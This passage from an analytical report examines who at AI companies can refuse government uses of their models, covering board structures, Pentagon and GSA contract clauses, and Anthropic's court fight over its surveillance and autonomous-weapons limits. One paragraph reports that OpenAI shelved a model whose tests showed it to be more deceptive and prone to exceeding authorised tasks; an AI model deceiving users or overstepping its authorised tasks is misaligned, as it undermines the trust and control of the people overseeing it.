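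The board could also overrule Amodei if he refused a contract that most directors wanted. The founders could do little to protect him, because their share does not elect a majority of directors. His position would depend on the directors the trust had chosen and on how much removing him would hurt the company. Anthropic's S-1 lists harm to Amodei's reputation as a business risk, so directors would presumably hesitate to dismiss him over one customer.

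The board may also never be asked about a sensitive government contract. No rule sending such contracts to the board appears among the powers Anthropic describes on the cover of the S-1, or in the accounts of the filing by Lichtenberg, Popular AI and Reuters.

### What Anthropic tells investors about the government

A company that sells shares must disclose the main risks to its business, and Anthropic's include the consequences of refusing the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company says the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and the company asked the full court to rehear the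 case.

Anthropic also warns that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the risk that export controls on its models return among its open disputes with Washington. The company nevertheless expects to keep speaking out about AI policy.

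Investors who bought the shares therefore knew that Anthropic had angered its largest potential customer. That may make it a little easier for the board to defend another refusal, since the company had disclosed the danger. But a risk warning does not oblige the directors to refuse anything, and a future board could cite it as a reason to settle.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

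OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of its directors and can remove them. The structure dates from October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her conditions for not opposing it. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A director who thought a police contract was unsafe could cite this rule, but another could reply that it doesn't apply to choosing customers, which is an ordinary business matter.

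The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer power to refuse. Under the same conditions, it can review how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and require safety measures. It can also halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board, which gives him some independence from the company's commercial interests.

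The committee could perhaps use this power against a government deployment. If an agency wanted a model on a network cut off from the internet, OpenAI might be unable to see what the model was doing. The committee could call the deployment unsafe and require better monitoring first. It would have a weaker case against a system that worked as intended, such as one that accurately identified protesters for the police. The objection would then be to the customer's purpose, which the conditions do not expressly let the committee judge.

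No public record shows that the committee ruled on the February 2026 Pentagon agreement, or that the foundation's board voted on it.

OpenAI's history also shows how hard it can be for a board to stand by a decision against its chief executive. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were able to do this, TIME explained, because they had no duty to increase profits, which is unusual for a board. But staff, investors and Microsoft pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The case did not involve a government customer, but a board that overruled its chief executive on a large defence contract could face similar pressure, and the government could add to it.

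### Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have no trust or foundation above their boards. Their shareholders elect the directors, who oversee management. But at Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold special shares that give them just over half the votes. Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX, so its other shareholders could not replace the directors to stop a contract he wanted. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its board is more exposed to pressure from large investors.

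Investors who object to government work can submit a proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. Such votes are usually advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority vote. In most proposals, investors ask the company to produce a report rather than refuse the work. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well the company prevents customers from using its technology to violate human rights. Its supporters had cited the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud.

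Amazon's shareholders voted on a much more direct proposal in 2019. It would have stopped sales of the company's facial recognition software to all government agencies unless the board concluded, after an independent evaluation, that the software did not contribute to human rights violations. The proposal won 2.4 per cent of the vote, while another that asked only for an independent study won 27.5 per cent. Many investors who wanted to know more about the risks were evidently unwilling to restrict sales.

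Vote totals mean less at founder-controlled companies. Page and Brin can together defeat any proposal at Alphabet, even if every other shareholder supports it. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders oppose can win at most 49.9 per cent of the vote.

### Stopping a release and refusing a customer

AI companies have more formal procedures for deciding whether a model is safe to release than for deciding who may use it. Anthropic staff have said the company's board is ultimately responsible for approving high-stakes decisions, such as deploying new frontier models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release.

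In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. It is unclear from Jain's explanation whether she made the decision, recommended it to Altman or carried out a ruling by the safety committee.

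The decision withheld the model from everyone, including government customers, but it does not count as a refusal of a government use. OpenAI had not turned down a government's request for a particular use, and agencies could keep using the company's earlier models.

A safety team can also gather better evidence against a model than against a customer. Without anyone's permission, it can run a model thousands of times and measure how often the model deceives users, but it can't test what a ministry will do with a working system after the contract begins. Its objection to a customer therefore rests on a judgment about the customer's laws and intentions, and the sales team may claim to know just as much about those. Shelving a model also affects all customers alike, whereas refusing one government offends a buyer that may be able to retaliate.

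The public record shows no board or committee at these companies with comparable power over a government use. The closest equivalents are Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review and OpenAI's control of its safety stack. There is also no publicly known vote by a board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's foundation to approve or refuse a particular government use. Directors may have discussed the Pentagon's demands at length without the public knowing, since companies rarely publish the minutes of their meetings.

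On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies made these commitments under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The six do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which host many of the models that agencies use.

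Nothing announced so far gives the teams or the auditors a say over customers. The standards could still affect government sales indirectly. If a company had to record every exception to its usage policy, for example, an auditor could check who approved each one and whether anyone objected. But the administration collecting these promises also demanded "any lawful use" from its suppliers, and it has little reason to ask for auditors who could help a company refuse it.

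## Government contracts: whether companies kept a right to refuse

A contract can leave no one in a company, including its board, with the authority to refuse a government use. Suppose the interior ministry has been using a company's model to score people's honesty for six months when the head of safety persuades the chief executive to stop it. If the contract forbids scoring people, the company can cite that clause and block the use. If the contract allows any lawful use, the chief executive must find a way out of the agreement, break it or let the scoring continue.

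### The agreements of July 2025

A lawsuit by The Intercept led the Pentagon to release part of its July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The release runs to more than 400 pages and includes later amendments. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon can brief the companies on its missions and its plans for AI, and give them data for testing. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their next models. Google also agreed to lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

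These terms give the companies only an advisory role. If an xAI engineer learned from a briefing that a military command planned to have Grok rank targets, the engineer could warn that the model was unreliable, but nothing in the shared terms that Biddle describes would let xAI stop the plan. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects even to companies giving advice, because they have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

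The blacked-out passages may contain stronger rights. The Pentagon added new deliverables to the agreements over time and withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Restrictions can also come from a usage policy outside the agreement. Tillipman reports that Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as use cases. But leaving a use off a list is weaker than forbidding it, because the customer can argue that the list only gave examples.

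Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the papers cast doubt on the limits companies claim to have set. All four companies had agreed to help refine models for areas that included "autonomous systems". That term is weak evidence of weapons work, because it also covers drones that deliver supplies.

### The order to remove company limits

Secretary of Defense Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition on 9 January 2026 to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

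Defense One (2026) explained that AI would need to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. Tillipman thinks the demand for models free from policy constraints can reasonably cover technical limits as well as contract terms. On that reading, the Pentagon would not want to rely on a model whose filters blocked lawful military requests.

The memo probably also made exceptions harder to negotiate. Before January, a company's lawyers could ask a contracting officer to exclude a particular use. An officer who agreed to that after the memo would be departing from the secretary's instructions, so the company would have to take the request to much more senior officials, as Anthropic did.

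Hegseth also wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. If a company's safety team needed two months to test a new model for military work, the company could lose a sale.

In June President Trump extended the policy to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their missions depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

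Read literally, the memorandum would not allow a company to suspend a live service, or perhaps even to use a filter that blocks a request during a mission. However, it is an instruction to agencies and does not change existing contracts, which an agency would have to renegotiate or end. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying that rule and gives suppliers no part in enforcing it.

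### The rule for civilian agencies

GSA first made a similar demand for civilian purchases, then retreated. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse" to produce an output or analysis because of the company's "discretionary policies".

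That draft would have overridden refusals made by software as well as those made by people. It did not require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical parameters set in training. A company would presumably have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but could have left in place any tendency to refuse that was trained into the model. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed to narrow the licence for a particular order.

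After protests from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June. It dropped the broad licence and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If an immigration agency bought a company's model to translate letters and then used it to score asylum seekers' honesty, the company could object under the June draft that the contract did not cover the new use. The company could not have relied on its own policy to refuse under the March draft.

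GSA issued its final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. The agency used a class deviation, which let it change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. That rulemaking is still to come. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can suspend its use of a model at any time. Her account of the changes does not mention any return of the "any lawful Government purpose" licence.

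The clause still takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A usage policy may therefore protect a company, but only where it doesn't conflict with the clause.

### OpenAI's agreement and its March changes

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026. The passages it has published allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as Hegseth wanted. The restrictions that follow refer mostly to existing law and Pentagon policy.

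The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control in a given situation, the clause doesn't either. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits.

The published text only partly supports this answer. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control has no date. The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Tillipman notes that without seeing the full contract, the public cannot judge how it preserves the old rules.

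OpenAI also relies on the agreement's limit to cloud deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This limit is a practical obstacle for some weapons, but software in a data centre can still recommend targets to people or machines elsewhere.

The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Critics feared this would still let the Pentagon analyse information it had bought, such as phone locations, browsing histories and financial records. Altman approached Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. The two sides had agreed on new wording by 2 March but had not formally signed it when Axios reported the change.

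The new text forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also states the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would give OpenAI a chance to refuse, because an agency would first have to ask for its agreement.

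Several lawyers and former officials remained unconvinced. The surveillance ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving interpretation to the Pentagon. She also worries about the word "intentionally". If analysts search for foreign spies and the model also produces files on Americans, the Pentagon can argue that it never intended to watch the Americans.

A former Pentagon official made the same objection in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, calling the word a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count assembling files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance", and he did not believe that the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't neutral, but his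 point about the undefined word doesn't depend on his motives. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, argued that only publishing the whole contract could settle the matter.

OpenAI did not publish the contract, and Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, wrote that she was not obliged to share the wording. When asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data on a large scale, she said it had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report describing how the government, including the Pentagon, collects such data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's view, they may have thought that "lawful" ruled out more uses than the Pentagon thought it did.

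OpenAI's best protection is probably its claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack. It can run and update classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, and it says staff with security clearances will stay involved. Someone at OpenAI could therefore block a use without first proving a breach of contract. But Altman told employees at a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". His remarks suggest that the Pentagon tolerates the classifiers for now, and that he doesn't want staff to use them to judge military missions.

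The blacked-out "System Oversight" section might show who can use this discretion. Biddle found no such section in the papers from Google or xAI. However, the released set includes only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents when he wrote. The section's absence from the earlier Google and xAI papers therefore does not show that those companies gave up a right that OpenAI kept.

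### Google's April terms

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The company described the deal as an extension of a November 2025 agreement. The Information, a technology news site, reported the deal's terms, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises that report.

The contract states that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance and "should not be used for" it. The same wording covers autonomous weapons that operate without "appropriate human oversight". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this wording discourages such uses but has no legal force, so the Pentagon could go ahead with them without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, adds that "appropriate human oversight"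 need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

Another sentence denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google could still argue that an operation was unlawful, but the Pentagon's lawyers would normally decide that first. Google also agreed to help the government adjust Google's safety filters on request, so an employee who used a filter to block a military task could be told to help loosen it.

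Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* that the company "can't veto usage". He is right that the contract gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google's reply and the contract both describe what the company thinks should happen, but neither gives anyone at Google a way to enforce it.

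| Subject | OpenAI, with the March changes | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
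| Safety filters | Full discretion, according to OpenAI | Google helps to adjust them on request |
| Veto over lawful operations | No mention in the published passages | Expressly none |

This comparison may make OpenAI's terms look better than they are, because OpenAI chose which passages to publish, while Google's less favourable terms were leaked. OpenAI's full contract could contain a sentence much like the one in Google's terms that denies the company a veto.

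### xAI and the signings of May 2026

xAI also holds a contract for classified work, but its terms are not public. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This was a rival's prediction, and it gives no evidence of what xAI signed.

The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies on 1 May, well before Hegseth's July deadline. It described the permitted uses as "lawful operational use", which is consistent with his order, but the press release is not enough to establish whether all eight accepted the same text. One company might have kept control of its filters while another gave it up. Some may also have obtained exclusions that neither side wants to publicise. The September appeals court ruling against Anthropic could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes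 with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

### One surveillance request under each text

A hypothetical request shows how much depends on a contract's wording. A Pentagon office that protects military bases buys phone-location records from a data broker. It wants a model to find every phone that was at protests outside American bases, match the phones to names and write a profile of each owner. The list covers 40,000 people, nearly all Americans. The office's lawyers approve the plan because the data was legally for sale.

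An agency's lawyers could realistically give such approval. The Intercept reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and that the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

If a contract's only condition on use were "any lawful use", the company would have no contractual basis for objecting to a lawful use. It could try to persuade the office or challenge the lawyers' reasoning. Its own usage policy would not help if the contract overrode it.

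OpenAI's February wording would probably permit the request too. The Pentagon could argue that records anyone can buy are not "private information" and that a search limited to protests at bases is not "unconstrained". An OpenAI lawyer could answer that a person's movements are private even after a broker sells them. The clause leaves this dispute unresolved, so the safety stack would be a more reliable way to stop the work.

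Under the March wording, OpenAI would have a much stronger case. The new text specifically mentions deliberate tracking of Americans and the use of commercially acquired information, and the office plans to do both. The exclusion of intelligence agencies would not apply, because an office that guards bases is not an intelligence agency. But the office could redescribe the project as a search for foreign agents near military sites. The same 40,000 people would appear in the results, and the dispute would shift to whether the Pentagon had "intentionally" used the system to watch them.

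Google could tell the office that its plan "should not" happen, but as Bullock reads the contract, the office could proceed without breaching it. If Gemini's filters blocked the profiles, the office could ask Google to adjust them, and Google has agreed to help.

An outright ban on mass surveillance of Americans, such as Anthropic demanded, would give the company the clearest ground to refuse. Its main advantage over wording that relies on existing law is that the parties would not first have to agree that the plan was illegal. They could still argue over whether surveillance of 40,000 people counts as "mass" surveillance.

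### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The released papers also show a possible refusal by OpenAI. One of several versions of the July 2025 agreement, numbered P00003, listed what OpenAI would deliver to the Pentagon, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not describe the "national security problem sets" they were meant for.

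Refusal rates matter because ordinary models decline many military questions. When Biddle asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it declined. A military version with a low refusal rate might answer such questions and still have other safeguards, but Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version, P00003. OpenAI denies that the signed version contained the phrase "minimal refusal rates". Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the language in an early draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. He said OpenAI had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'".

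The government's account changed several times:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The Pentagon released the document without marking it as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and explained that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
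4. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
5. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer stated that it "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would provide the correct one, with no definite date.
6. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, stated that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

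Bliss's statement is narrower than OpenAI's. It would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on 6 February and a later version had replaced it. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading on mission models, but the Pentagon blacked out all of the section's text. The next day OpenAI said publicly that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off".

OpenAI's account is plausible, since companies routinely strike clauses from drafts and an official handling hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong file. The Pentagon eventually supported that account, but its own lawyer had earlier confirmed the opposite, and neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI gave The Intercept the correct contract.

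The episode does not yet count as an exercised refusal. The Pentagon made an identifiable request when it asked in writing for a model that would rarely decline, though it named no particular use. The evidence that OpenAI said no is the company's own statement, which the Pentagon later supported. But Evans did not identify who rejected the clause. It could have been Altman, or a lawyer who was editing a routine draft and had no power to hold up the deal if the Pentagon insisted.

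The result is also uncertain, because removing the phrase would have changed what OpenAI had to deliver, but the company could still have supplied a model that rarely refused. Outsiders would need the signed version of P00003, earlier drafts showing who changed them, and evidence of how the delivered model behaved to classify the episode as an exercised refusal.

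## Court records: Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Outsiders know far more about Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms than about the clause OpenAI says it rejected, because Anthropic sued and the government had to give the court its own records. The fullest account is a 59-page order that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. Lin granted summary judgment, which a judge can do without a trial when the two sides do not dispute the facts that matter.

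Some undisputed facts were not confirmed by anyone outside Anthropic. Lin's description of the decisive meeting, for example, comes from a sworn declaration by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Pentagon officials attended the meeting and could have contradicted her, but the government did not dispute her account.

### The demand to drop all restrictions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove all its usage restrictions. The new contract would let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

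The restrictions had caused little trouble until then. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded the restrictions as a security risk in that period.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans. Lin's order does not list the dropped restrictions or name the person who agreed to drop them. Dropping them was also a decision about government use, and it probably changed what the Pentagon could do with Claude more than the later refusal did.

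From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email over the two remaining bans and exchanged draft contract language. The emails became public at the end of June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, an article for The Next Web, found that Amodei's position had stayed consistent.

On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In one of his emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

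Both sides also made their case in public. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memo in January, and reporters quoted him saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published an essay the same month that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. In their emails, he and Michael both mentioned the "noise" in the press. This publicity later became the central issue in Lin's court.

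### The ultimatum and the answer

Amodei, Heck and other Anthropic representatives met Hegseth and his officials on 24 February. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or that anyone had tampered with them.

At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also said the government might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

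Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger. Anthropic could still refuse the terms under a designation, though it would be punished for doing so. Compulsion under the Act would have overridden its refusal, whatever Amodei thought of the terms. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide whether the law can force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

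Amodei answered on 26 February in a public statement on behalf of Anthropic. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values, and that some uses are beyond what the technology can do safely and reliably. He concluded that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

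The next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. But the negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei another draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, and added that he was running out of time.

Lin's order does not reproduce the language the two men were close to agreeing on. That language could have preserved both bans in words the Pentagon could accept, or weakened them to something like OpenAI's terms. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei therefore refused the terms then on offer but was still willing to consider others. The email exchange in the record ends on 4 March, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

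### Who decided

Amodei is the only person at Anthropic on record as answering the Pentagon's demand. He negotiated the text, attended the meeting and announced the refusal, and the company acted on what he said. Hegseth also treated him as the decision-maker, naming both him and the company in his public attack on 27 February.

The evidence on his colleagues is thinner:

- Heck attended the meeting and described it for the court. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that she could have accepted or rejected the terms herself.
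- The chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder, gave a declaration about Anthropic's negotiating position and its reasons.
- Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, explained how the Pentagon receives and tests new versions of Claude.

These declarations are evidence in a lawsuit that began after the refusal. Kaplan's shows that he knew the company's reasons and was willing to defend them under oath, but not that Amodei needed his agreement in February. Kaplan referred to limits that "we have determined are essential", where "we" could mean the founders, the senior managers or the company in general. Amodei was no more specific when he told employees, in a 27 February memo that The Information published, that Anthropic had held "our red lines with integrity".

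Lin's order does not mention Anthropic's board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or any safety committee. The omission is only weak evidence that they played no part, because Lin had to decide whether the government had broken the law and had no reason to ask how Anthropic had reached its position.

The record fits several accounts of the decision equally well. Amodei may have decided alone and told the board afterwards, the board may have voted, or the founders may have agreed years earlier that these two limits were non-negotiable. The difference would matter in the next dispute, because if Amodei decided alone, a successor with other views could accept the same terms without consulting anyone, whereas reversing a board resolution would require at least another vote. Board minutes from February 2026 or a director's testimony could show which happened, but neither is public.

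The role of the safety staff is just as unclear. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's position rested partly on its training and testing of Claude, so some employees presumably produced results that supported him. They may have greatly influenced the decision without having a formal say in it. The public also does not know whether anyone at Anthropic argued for signing.

### An exception by telephone

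In a declaration of 24 March, Michael said that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. This detail is disputed. Such an arrangement would let Anthropic refuse individual uses as they arose, a much more direct power than refusing a contract.

Suppose a warship's crew wanted Claude to control the ship's defences against a swarm of drones without a person approving each shot. Under the arrangement Michael described, an officer would have to phone Anthropic for permission. Someone there would then approve or refuse a single military action, perhaps within seconds and without knowing much about the situation.

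Michael had earlier written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", a charge based on this offer. Anthropic could reasonably have regarded the offer as a concession, since the call would have been needed only for uses the contract already prohibited, though a military officer would understandably find the idea intolerable. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

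Her order does not identify who would have answered the phone. That person would have held the strongest power of refusal described in the case. The job would also have been hard to do well, because a mistaken approval or refusal could lead to deaths.

### Anthropic's reasons and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic gave the Pentagon a technical reason for keeping the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. It believed Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given how grave the consequences of a mistake could be. This objection might not apply to a later model, and engineers could test whether that model was reliable enough.

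The argument about surveillance depended more on the law. Anthropic told Michael that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen. The imagined plan to profile 40,000 phone owners from records lawfully for sale is an example. If the law does not yet address such surveillance, a promise to act lawfully offers little protection. Anthropic also raised a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

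Kaplan's declaration adds a third reason, that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better models or new surveillance laws would not necessarily resolve this objection, and engineers and lawyers have no special expertise in it. A board or a group of founders would normally settle such a question, which makes their absence from the record more frustrating.

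The Pentagon replied that no supplier may hold a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. There is a serious argument for this position. Voters can remove a president, and courts can punish soldiers who break the law, but neither can hold the chief executive of a private company to account for a military failure. A commander whose equipment came from 50 suppliers also could not work under 50 companies' separate rules.

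But Amodei had only declined to supply his own product for two purposes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

The government made a better argument in court, at the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which Parloff (2026) summarised for Lawfare. James Harlow of the Justice Department argued that an army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can inspect a large AI model like Claude that way. A company with strong moral views could build new limits into the next version without telling the Pentagon, he argued, so the Pentagon has to be able to trust its supplier.

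Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, answered that the same is true of every company that makes such models. He added that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted and done the damage quietly, instead of taking a public stand over contract terms. His point about saboteurs is convincing, but it does not fully answer Harlow, because a customer may reasonably worry about a well-meaning supplier that makes its models more cautious than the customer wants.

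### A refusal of terms, not of an operation

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for permission to use Claude for anything lawful. As far as the record shows, it never asked Anthropic to help with a particular surveillance programme or to put Claude into a particular weapon. Anthropic withheld permission for two categories of use, and nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon intended to use Claude for either.

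The closest thing in the record to an objection to a real operation is a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the details from the later appeals court opinion. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

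Neither Michael nor the government's lawyers identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. The executive's question was therefore not a refusal, but the government still used it as evidence that Anthropic was untrustworthy. Harlow told Lin that no company executive had any business questioning how the military used the technology. If the government takes that view generally, it will deter employees from asking what a customer is doing with a model, and they can hardly object to a use they don't know about.

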